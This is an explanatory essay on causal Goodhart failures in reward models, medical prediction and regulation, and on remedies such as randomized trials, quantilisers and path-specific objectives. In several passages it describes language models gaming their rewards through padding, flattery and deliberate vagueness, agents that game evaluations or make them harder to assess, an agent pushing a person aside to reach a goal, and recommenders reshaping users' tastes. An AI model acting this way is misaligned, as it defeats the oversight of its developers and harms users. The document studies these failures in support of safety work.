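The causal failure begins when the language model is trained against the reward model, not in the reward model's weights. The language model can raise its score by padding its answers or by making them more informative, and the outcome depends largely on which change is easier to learn.

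### Changing one feature at a time

Comparing a reward model's average scores for long and short answers gives the observational slope of the score on length. This slope doesn't isolate the effect of length on the score, because long answers also differ from short ones in other ways. Measuring that effect, the interventional slope, requires changing an answer's length while keeping everything else the same.

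Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, do this by having a language model rewrite each answer, but the language model also tidies things that nobody asked it to change. They tested whether a reward model scores film reviews differently if they begin with a vowel, which it presumably doesn't. One review that began with "It" and was full of typing errors scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with "Great" scored −5.6, but only because the language model had also corrected the spelling.

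Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text a second time and comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite changed the opening back to "It" but kept the corrected spelling, and the score stayed at −5.6. The estimated effect of an initial vowel is therefore zero, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that it lowers the score by 2 points. As the researchers added typing errors to more of the words in reviews that began with a vowel, the simpler estimates moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

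They then applied the method to leading reward models. They found that simple comparisons had greatly overstated the effects of length, and suggest that "length bias" may be mainly a product of poor measurement. One reward model designed to remove several biases, including length, had improved less than it seemed to, and may have started to penalise complexity by accident.

The double rewrite works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and add a fixed amount to the score, but neither condition is certain. A language model may drop facts when it shortens an answer and be unable to restore them when it lengthens the answer again. The method also measures only how a feature affects the score, and for causal Goodhart we need to know how the feature affects quality too.

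In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured both links. They used double rewrites to strengthen one feature of an answer at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of answers, with three people per pair. Four reward models and three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same kinds of pair.

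The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 per cent of the time on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than 50 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Some strong preferences matched people's own. The models favoured lists in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but disagreed with people only about 15 per cent of the time because people liked the lists too. The models favoured padding in only 60.1 per cent of pairs, which fits the finding that length itself matters less than people had thought.

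On average, the five features correlated weakly and negatively with human preference (−0.12) but positively with scores from a strong reward model (+0.36). Training a language model on those scores would therefore tend to reward writing that people like less.

The data used to train the reward models help explain this. When one of two answers contained jargon and the other did not, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. Once the rewrites isolated jargon, people liked it less than the training data had suggested. Bharadwaj and colleagues think features stand out more when isolated than when mixed with others, as they are in ordinary answers. Perhaps people had chosen the answers with jargon for the writer's expertise and put up with the jargon.

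The study covers only single questions in English, and its rewritten answers may not resemble those a language model would learn to write. It also didn't include training a language model against these scores, so it measures the conditions for a causal failure without testing whether one occurs.

### Training reward models on causal variations

Isolated changes that expose the problem can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the answer people had rejected, and trained reward models to prefer the answer they had chosen. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, while their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, hardly changed.

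The average combines improvements and setbacks. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery, two features the models had not favoured more than people did. This is unsurprising, because every new example marks the feature down. The training teaches that lists are bad, when it should teach that they are neutral or, for some questions, useful.

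Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train a reward model without having to name the misleading features. A language model lists what should matter for each question, such as accuracy or relevance, and then writes versions of an answer that are better or worse in one of these respects. To teach the reward model to ignore irrelevant features, they also take two answers about, say, exercise, attach them to a question about something else and label the pair a tie. Neither answers the new question, so only irrelevant features could make one score higher.

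With one 9-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2 to 87.8 per cent. The gain was largest for safety (77.5 to 87.1), followed by difficult chat questions (63.6 to 72.3) and reasoning (85.9 to 94.4). Training without the ties helped less. Some results were less favourable. With a Bradley–Terry model, an earlier method called RRM did better on difficult chat questions (69.2 per cent against 65.8).

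Srivastava and colleagues also used their reward model to choose the best of several answers. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 rated the answer chosen with their model as better in 44.8 per cent of cases, the one chosen with the ordinary reward model as better in 21.9 per cent, and the rest as ties. With four answers, the figures were 28.1 and 13.9 per cent. The ratio was about two to one both times, and the gap was wider with 32 answers because there were fewer ties.

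Best-of-n sampling only selects among answers the model has already generated, however, so a good result there can't show that the reward model would withstand reinforcement learning. Using an AI judge is also questionable, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose flattering answers in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about half for people.

Yang and colleagues tested their method with reinforcement learning. It splits the reward model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and lets only the first affect the score. Training adjusts the split until a second network fails to predict people's preferences from the other part. They report that language models trained against the resulting scores consistently outperformed those trained with earlier reward models, in both mathematics and dialogue, and that the scores were less sensitive to length and flattery.

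It isn't clear why the split should separate causes from features that merely correlate with them. If length predicts preferences in the data, removing everything predictive from the second part should push length into the first, where it can affect the score. A further penalty on excess information in the first part may remove length when content already predicts the choice. This is plausible, but preference records alone can't guarantee it, for the same reason that medical records can't be used to determine which of two possible worlds produced them. The reported improvements are better evidence for the method than its causal labels are.

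In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct the question from the answer. This should be easy when the answer addresses the question, whereas padding and flattery would look much the same whatever the question was. The decoder favoured an original answer over a version with added stylistic quirks 87.7 per cent of the time. Using its error as an extra training signal raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent.

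The decoder also has an omitted path. A refusal to answer a harmful question can look off-topic, while a dangerous answer matches the question closely. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the decoder's signal off when it disagrees too strongly with people's choice. Being on topic is also not the same as being good, since the decoder was no better than chance at telling the answers people preferred from those they rejected.

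### Correlation and matching

These repairs all assume that a learner can go wrong if it ignores the causal structure behind its data. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a 2025 machine-learning workshop paper, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that learning without knowledge of this structure can lead to a misalignment between the true goal and the proxy. They distinguish three structures. The first is the familiar confounder, as when informativeness drives both length and quality. They present the second, "mirror confounding", as new, and adapt the third, a "cascading" structure, from earlier work. Their result is theoretical and doesn't establish how large the misalignment is in any working system.

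*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, argues that analysts should check whether improvements in a proxy still match improvements in the goal as optimisation continues. Analysts often check instead whether the proxy correlates with the goal.

The governor on James Watt's steam engine uses feedback to match the supply of steam to the demand. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. When a heavier load slows the engine, the arms drop and open the steam valve. When the engine speeds up, they rise and close it. Developers who train a language model on a score also rely on feedback. They want each rise in the score to bring a matching rise in quality, and training stops being useful when the score rises without that improvement.

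The correlation between scores and quality can stay the same even when training raises scores without improving quality. If a round of training adds 1 point to every score through padding and changes nothing else, scores correlate with quality exactly as before, just as a barometer's readings still correlate with the weather after its scale is shifted.

The governor also shows how feedback can hide a cause. *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (Weinberger, 2023) uses it to characterise systems in which two quantities are statistically independent although one affects the other. The thermostat that kept every office at 20 °C was one such system. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) corrects the common idea that such devices hold the controlled quantity constant. An engine's speed has to change a little before the governor can respond.

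The talk in effect proposes measuring the interventional slope repeatedly. This is the right quantity to measure, but it requires a direct measure of the goal after each round, and people adopt proxies because such measures are slow or expensive. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) addresses this problem by proposing calibrated surrogate metrics for outcomes such as users' long-run satisfaction and expert judgement.

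### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A prediction model can cause the same failure if a doctor acts on its output, even if no other system is trained on it. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model, fitted to hospital records, in which asthma appeared to protect people with pneumonia from dying. Hospitals had recognised these patients as high-risk and treated them intensively, which lowered their death rate.

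Suppose 5 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and 20 per cent would die without it, while 10 per cent of other patients die. The model correctly predicts the lowest death rate for patients with asthma. But if a hospital starts sending home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, it takes away the care that made the prediction true, and the death rate of patients with asthma rises from 5 to 20 per cent. Adding treatment to the records would not help if every patient with asthma had received intensive care, because the records would include no patients with asthma who went without it.

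Here, a later check would show that the prediction had failed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a more troubling possibility, in which a model harms patients and still looks accurate afterwards.

Suppose a hospital has 200 cancer patients, half with fast-growing tumours and half with slow-growing ones. A model predicts from past records that 40 per cent of the patients with fast-growing tumours and 70 per cent of the others will survive the year. Because the patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, the doctors decide to spare them an unpleasant treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond well to the treatment, and only 10 per cent of those patients survive without it.

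| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survival when everyone is treated | Survival when doctors follow the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Thirty more people die, but the model's score on a common measure of accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.81, because the patients it predicted would do badly now do worse. The measure is the share of pairs, each made up of one survivor and one patient who died, in which the model gave the survivor the better outlook, counting ties as half.

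Comparing predicted with actual survival rates would expose the change, since the model predicts 40 per cent for fast-growing tumours and the actual rate is now 10. But the hospital may respond by refitting the model to the new records. The model will then predict 10 per cent for these tumours, which will be correct for as long as doctors withhold the treatment. The low figure will also seem to justify withholding it.

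Stable accuracy is not reassuring either. If the predicted survival rates for both groups were correct before the doctors used the model and remain correct afterwards, using it has not changed survival in either group. The hospital needs to know how many patients live under each way of making decisions, which predictive accuracy doesn't measure.

### Learned errors and deliberate gaming

None of these failures requires an AI system to try to fool anyone. The dog's reward depends on the weather, not the barometer reading, so pressing the button loses it points by its own standard. A language model that pads its answers, by contrast, does well by the standard its developers trained it on. In that case, the developers are the regulator whose proxy has failed.

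*Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, defines reward hacking as optimising a badly specified objective without doing the intended task. It contrasts this with misgeneralisation, in which a system extrapolates in an unintended way from feedback that may be correct. Padding is reward hacking under this definition, even if the language model has no representation of the reward model. The barometer error is closer to misgeneralisation, because the dog's rewards were correct.

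Deliberate gaming would be a narrower case, in which the system takes the scoring process into account and acts to influence it. Gao and colleagues did not expect this to affect their 2022 experiments because they judged the models too weak to manipulate the proxy actively. They warned that their results might not hold for more capable systems, so their judgement is no guide to current ones.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a related distinction between what it calls the Goodhart and Campbell regimes. In the Goodhart regime, an agent shifts effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation measures, and better measurement helps. In the Campbell regime, the agent spends some of its effort on making the evaluation worse, for example by producing outputs that are harder to assess. The paper presents its claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures.

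Vagueness fits both sides of this distinction. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong. A reward model could learn this tendency from the data, and a language model could then learn to be vague through ordinary training, as it might learn to pad its answers. Its answers would still be harder to assess, which defines the Campbell regime, even though nobody planned it.

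One way to test for gaming is to change the scoring without retraining the language model. For example, developers could tell the model that its next answers will lose points for length. The padding should disappear if the model was adding it to raise its score, and is more likely to persist if it was a habit. The test can mislead in both directions. A model that pads out of habit may shorten its answers because it follows instructions well, and one that games its scores may keep padding because it treats the announcement as false.

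## Preventing and detecting causal failures

### Selecting instead of intervening

Garrabrant's main remedy is to choose among existing cases by their proxy values without changing those values. The investor who bought well-staffed shops did this and made money, while the manager lost money relying on the same correlation.

The gain grows slowly with the number of cases to choose from. In the shop equations, the best-staffed of 10 shops has an expected profit 1.1 above average. The figure is 1.8 for the best-staffed of 100 shops and 2.3 for the best-staffed of 1,000.

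Often there is nothing to select from. A doctor can't swap a patient with high blood pressure for one with low blood pressure, and a government has only one economy. Selection also turns into intervention once people learn the criterion and respond to it, as the schools did when they drilled students for the exam. Selection therefore works best when nobody expects the choice to be repeated.

### Small random trials

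A regulator who has to intervene can first try the action on a few randomly chosen cases and measure the goal itself, not just the proxy. If CAST had counted only extra heartbeats, the drugs would have looked like a success.

The shop manager mainly needs to know whether hiring raises or lowers profit. Two extra employees cost a shop 1 unit. With n shops in each group, the standard error of the measured effect is about 1.58 × √(2/n), which gives these chances that the trial will point the wrong way:

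| Shops in each group | Wrong sign after adding 2 employees | Wrong sign after adding 0.2 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 44% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 39% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 8% |
| 4,000 | almost 0 | 0.2% |

Testing a push one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many shops. Forty shops that each lose 1 unit lose 40 in total, while 4,000 shops that each lose 0.1 lose 400. So when harm is proportional to the size of the push, a strong push in a few shops does less total damage than a weak push in many. When there may be a threshold, as with the bank's cash, a strong push could cause the disaster.

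The manager can also make the trial more precise by comparing each shop with its own results from the year before. If a shop's profits in successive years correlate at 0.9, last year's profit explains 81 per cent of the variance in this year's. A trial with about 190 shops is then as precise as one with 1,000 shops that doesn't use the earlier results.

Even a precise trial can miss a loss that appears late. Suppose the loss takes two years to appear, and the company starts with 10 shops in the scheme and doubles the number every six months because the early results look fine. By the time the first 10 shops show a loss, 160 shops have hired the extra staff. The company can avoid this by waiting two years before it expands, but only if it knows how long to wait.

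Irreversible harm is worse, especially when it is so rare that a trial can miss it. If a drug kills 1 patient in 200, a trial that gives it to 50 patients has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no deaths from it. Seeing none in 50 is compatible with a death rate as high as 6 per cent. A trial does limit the harm to the people in it, but when everyone depends on one system, such as a single bank or the atmosphere, there is no separate sample to experiment on.

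In the discussion under *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim says that identifying causes while interfering as little as possible is itself a hard problem. The shop figures support this, because interfering less in each shop required interfering in many more shops.

### Learning the causal structure first

Garrabrant also suggested using statistics to infer the causal structure, and checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it. Manheim replied that this is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every case in manageable time as the number of variables grows. He had also demanded that randomised trials cover every combination of settings. When a reader asked in what sense the problem was NP-hard, Manheim pointed to a paper on making decisions when causes are unclear, and said that computational complexity was not his area.

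*Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012) supports him better. It shows that finding the simplest graph that can exactly reproduce a given set of probabilities is NP-hard. This holds even if the learner has unlimited data and can consult an "oracle" that instantly reports whether any two variables are independent once others are known.

Their proof starts from the puzzle of removing as few arrows as possible from a diagram so that no loops remain, which is already known to be hard. It converts any such puzzle into a learning problem whose solution would also solve the puzzle, adding a hidden variable for every arrow.

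The result concerns the worst case. The problem becomes manageable, for example, if some graph over the measured variables captures all their dependences and independences, and each variable has no more than a known number of direct causes. Chickering and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold in most real situations. Their result is also limited to passive data and does not cover someone who can run experiments.

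Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, show that experiments can help enormously. If an experimenter can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough to find every causal relation among N variables (for N above 2). If the experimenter can randomise any number at once, roughly log₂(N) + 1 are enough. Eight variables, A to H, need four experiments:

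- Randomise A, B, C and D.
- Randomise A, B, E and F.
- Randomise A, C, E and G.
- Randomise nothing and just observe.

For any pair of variables, at least one of the first three experiments randomises one and leaves the other alone. This shows whether an arrow runs from the randomised variable to the other. The last experiment shows whether the pair has any direct link. If it does, and no arrow runs from the randomised variable to the other, the arrow must run the other way.

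Twenty variables need only five experiments, which is consistent with Manheim's demand for 1,048,576 combinations of twenty on/off settings because one experiment can cover many combinations. An experiment that randomises ten of the settings, for example, already contains 1,024 combinations of those ten. Five experiments may be enough, but each could be enormous, because Eberhardt and colleagues assume that every experiment has enough data to reveal all the dependences perfectly. They warn that their bounds are not statistical.

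They also assume no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in how cases enter the sample. They conjecture that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂(N) larger ones, would still be enough if there were hidden causes. Many systems in which causal Goodhart occurs break these assumptions. For example, birds and insects affect each other's numbers, and a thermostat works by feedback. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) cites later work on designing experiments when some variables are hidden or the budget is limited.

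Manheim is right that nobody can count on recovering a complicated system's whole causal graph, and no method finds causal links to a variable that nobody listed. But a regulator seldom needs the whole graph. Someone who removes the birds from randomly chosen, well-separated farms and weighs the harvests will see the damage done by insects, even if they never thought of insects, because the harvest reflects every path from the birds to the crop. The graph matters when the regulator wants to apply the result elsewhere or combine the action with others that the trial left out.

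### Limiting the action

Another approach accepts that the regulator's model may be wrong and tries to keep the action small. An impact penalty changes what the regulator maximises:

Score of a plan = predicted gain in the proxy − λ × predicted impact

where λ sets how much impact counts. Manheim's objection is that the predicted impact comes from the same faulty model as the plan. People who judge a plan by its projected results have the same problem.

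On the toy farm, a program that models insect numbers as constant predicts a gain of 3 units of harvest for each bird it removes, but each removal actually loses 2. If the penalty is on changes to insect numbers, the program predicts no change, so the penalty is zero.

But a penalty can instead apply to the action itself, which needs no model of the consequences. Suppose removing r birds costs the program r²/2 points:

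Score = 3r − r²/2

The score is highest at r = 3, so the program removes three of the ten birds. With the penalty, the harvest falls from 60 to 54 instead of to 40. But Manheim's argument shows that the penalty applies to useful actions as well as harmful ones, so it would have limited a good plan just as much.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a more elaborate penalty called attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. If one of the extra goals is to have many birds on the farm, killing all the birds makes that goal unattainable, so the penalty is large even if the agent has no information about why the birds are useful.

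This partly answers Manheim, since a model that is wrong about insects can still correctly predict that dead birds won't come back. It would help less with the heating program that shut the vents. The program can reopen the vents at any time, so shutting them seems to remove no options, and a model that leaves out damp won't predict the mould.

Readers of Manheim's post made three other proposals:

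- Penalise changes in the predicted causal structure of the world, even if the predictions before and after are both wrong.
- Give the AI system people's own causal model along with the metric, so that it can check whether a plan breaks their assumptions.
- Have the system explain how its plan will raise the proxy. If the proxy is an online happiness questionnaire and the plan involves hacking the website, nobody needs to understand the hacking to reject the plan.

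Manheim was unsure how the first could work, because causal structure can be arbitrarily complex. He objected that the other two require people to understand the domain, which they often don't. An AI system might understand it better, but he thought relying on it would still fail if its understanding of causes grew more slowly than its capabilities.

The questionnaire example is convincing because the explanation includes the bad step, but an explanation wouldn't show an omitted causal path. If a program proposed removing the birds, its explanation would be that birds eat grain, which is true and is what Chinese officials believed in 1958.

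Comparing several models can sometimes reveal what one leaves out. Suppose three models of the farm assume that each bird prevents 0, 2 or 5 units of insect damage. They predict that removing a bird will change the harvest by +3, +1 or −2. The predictions differ in sign, so the farmer knows to run a trial first. Manheim suggested that an AI system might be safe if it could identify where causes are poorly understood and take extra care there. But if three models built from the same records all leave out the insects, they will all predict +3, and the farmer may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

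### Quantilisers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantiliser, a way to limit harm without having to predict it. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take in the same situation. It ranks these by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it copies people, and as q shrinks towards zero it gets closer to maximising the proxy, but only among actions people might take.

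Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest by 1/q, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm the action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D) / q

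A quantiliser that picks from the top 10 per cent causes at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. MIRI adds that no strategy with the same limit on harm can score higher on the proxy.

Suppose the heating company has 1,000 plans that building managers have used. One plan shuts the vents, saves 20 per cent of the energy and causes £100,000 of damp damage. The other 999 do no harm, and their savings are spread evenly between 0 and 10 per cent.

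| Rule | Chance of shutting the vents | Average energy saved | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a random manager | 0.1% | 5.0% | £100 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 1% | 9.6% | £1,000 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 10% | 11.0% | £10,000 |
| Maximise the saving | 100% | 20% | £100,000 |

The first quantiliser nearly doubles the saving and adds £900 of expected damage. The second raises the saving by only 1.4 percentage points more and adds another £9,000 of expected damage.

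The derivation does not depend on why an action does harm, so the bound covers omitted paths as well as any other cause. But the bound holds only if an action does the same harm when the quantiliser takes it as when people took it. Suppose 1 per cent of managers heat their buildings at 3 a.m., and this plan scores best. If a quantiliser with q = 0.01 runs every building, a hundred times as many will heat at 3 a.m. If the night price of electricity rises in proportion to their number, each will also pay a hundred times the price rise. The total extra cost is then 10,000 times what it was, while the bound allows an increase of at most 100 times. This is another case of causal Goodhart, because the quantiliser's use of the plan changed the plan's effects.

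The bound is also only as good as the trusted distribution. Suppose that before CAST, a tenth of doctors gave flecainide to patients with extra heartbeats, and that it suppressed the beats better than any other treatment doctors tried. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that ranked treatments by this proxy would give the drug to every such patient.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. With q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten choices made separately can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. This doesn't matter much if harm simply adds up across choices, but if it takes a whole sequence to do the harm, the designers would have to rank complete sequences instead of single actions.

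*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. It splits true performance into the explicit reward given to the agent and an implicit part that nobody wrote down. If the implicit part is never positive and averages at least −k under the trusted distribution, a quantiliser's true performance is at least its explicit reward minus k/q.

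When the implicit part can be positive, its average can look safe even when some actions cause large losses. Suppose half the farmers in a district keep their hedges and gain 10 units each from the birds that live there. The other half plough up their hedges, gain some land and lose 10 units each to insects. The implicit part averages zero, but a quantiliser with q = 0.5 that ranks farmers by the land they plant will copy the ploughers and lose 10 units every time. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

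Carey also tested quantilisers on three games, using recordings of people playing. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley, and the proxy was how far right it was. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which players could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a strategy the designer didn't want.

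In all three games, the quantilisers had better true scores than agents trained to maximise the proxy. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. That guarantee assumes an exact quantiliser, whereas Carey's had to learn from a limited set of recordings. His abstract says that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is too generous. None of the games tested whether the bound holds when the agent's actions change the effects of later actions.

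*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) extends the idea to an agent that moves between states, some of which have a false observed reward. The agent explores every state, then settles in one picked at random from those with a high observed reward. Suppose there are 100 states, the observed rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one is false. The best cut-off is 1 − √(1/100) = 0.9. About ten states meet it, at most one of them is worthless, and the agent's expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that picks the highest observed reward may settle in the false state and get nothing. The calculation assumes a fixed number of false states, so it wouldn't apply if the agent's exploring made more of them false.

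According to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, training a quantiliser is an open problem. Best-of-n sampling is a rough substitute with a similar limit on expected harm. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n answers drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times its ordinary probability. Choosing the best of ten answers therefore carries at most ten times the expected harm of drawing one. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless its designers add one.

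### Closing off a route

Sometimes people know which way of raising a proxy they want to rule out. A video service may want to get more clicks by recommending videos that suit its users, but not by making their tastes easier to predict. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a state like users' tastes "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what we want it to be and easy to do harm by manipulating it. Their method rewards an agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state.

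To score an action, the designers work out what the reward would be if the agent took the action but the delicate state developed as it would have under some default behaviour. In the heating example, the thermometer reading was the room temperature plus some warming from a vent. The path-specific score of a plan would be

Score = room temperature under the plan + vent warming under the default

The second term is the same for every plan, so blowing warm air at the thermometer gains nothing.

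Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to clear the way. The path-specific agent evaluates each action as if the person were still on the path, so pushing doesn't raise its expected score and it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent treats the short route as clear and takes it. This differs from an impact penalty, which discourages changes to the world whatever the agent's reason for making them.

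Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Three versions of the path-specific score slowed the change in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to change people's tastes doesn't stop a system from changing them as a side effect. The method is safe only if such side effects are harmless, a condition the researchers call stability. They say that an example can show that a system is unstable, but that proving stability is an open problem.

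The designers need to know a great deal:

- They need a causal graph that includes the delicate state, and a way to observe that state at least partly.
- They must decide what counts as delicate, which is partly a moral question.
- They must choose a default and predict how the delicate state would develop under it.

Experiments can't, in general, supply the last item, because the score depends on what would happen if the agent pushed the person and the person had not moved, and both can't happen in the same run of the world. Beyond one time step, experiments usually can't measure these effects, though designers can compute them in a simulation. The method can therefore block only routes that people have identified and modelled, so it offers no protection against damp if damp is missing from the graph.

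### Choosing and using metrics

Managers and officials can rarely draw such a graph, but they can often choose what to measure and whom to tell. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) collects advice for them. Much of it is about people gaming a metric, and only some of it helps when the regulator's action breaks the link between the metric and the goal without anyone trying to cheat.

| Advice | Against gaming | Against other causal failures |
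|---|---|---|
| Think through how the metric affects the goal | Helps a little | Helps if someone spots the missing path |
| Use several metrics | Makes gaming harder | Helps if they respond to different paths |
| Keep the metric secret | Helps until people guess it | Helps only if the failure comes from people's reactions |
| Choose the weights afterwards | Helps | Same as secrecy |
| Draw the weights at random | Makes gaming pay less | Doesn't help by itself |
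| Give randomly chosen groups different metrics | Doesn't help by itself | Shows how each metric affects the goal |
| Reward a standard, not a maximum | Reduces the temptation | Limits the dose |

Thinking about causes takes little effort and catches simple errors. For example, a school might reward attendance because students who attend class learn more. Manheim points out that the extra students may sleep or disrupt the lesson. Asking beforehand how attendance is supposed to produce learning would raise that possibility.

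Extra metrics help only when they don't share a weakness. Ten more thermometers would not have helped the heating company detect damp, but one humidity sensor would have. Similarly, testing students in more subjects does nothing about cheating if they can cheat on every test. Manheim suggests spreading rewards over many measures when nobody understands the causes, so that no single measure changes the system much. This is a sensible precaution, but many small effects can still add up if they all act on the same omitted causal path.

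Secrecy can keep a proxy informative as well as stop cheats. If students don't know that a teacher is recording who asks questions, the number of questions remains a fair sign of interest, because the teacher is only observing. Once the teacher gives marks for questions, students ask pointless ones. Secrecy can't help the captain who turns the barometer's needle, because the weather doesn't react to the captain. It also becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded, and they may find it unfair.

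Giving different metrics to randomly chosen groups is the most useful check for causal failure, because it is a small randomized trial. A school district could reward attendance in randomly chosen schools, then compare what students learned there and in the other schools. The district would need a measure of learning that no school is rewarded for raising, and enough schools to detect a difference.

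Rewarding a standard is also risky, because people may treat a limit as a target. After regulators capped the hours airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule their crews as close to the cap as possible. Manheim thinks some crews may now be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours.
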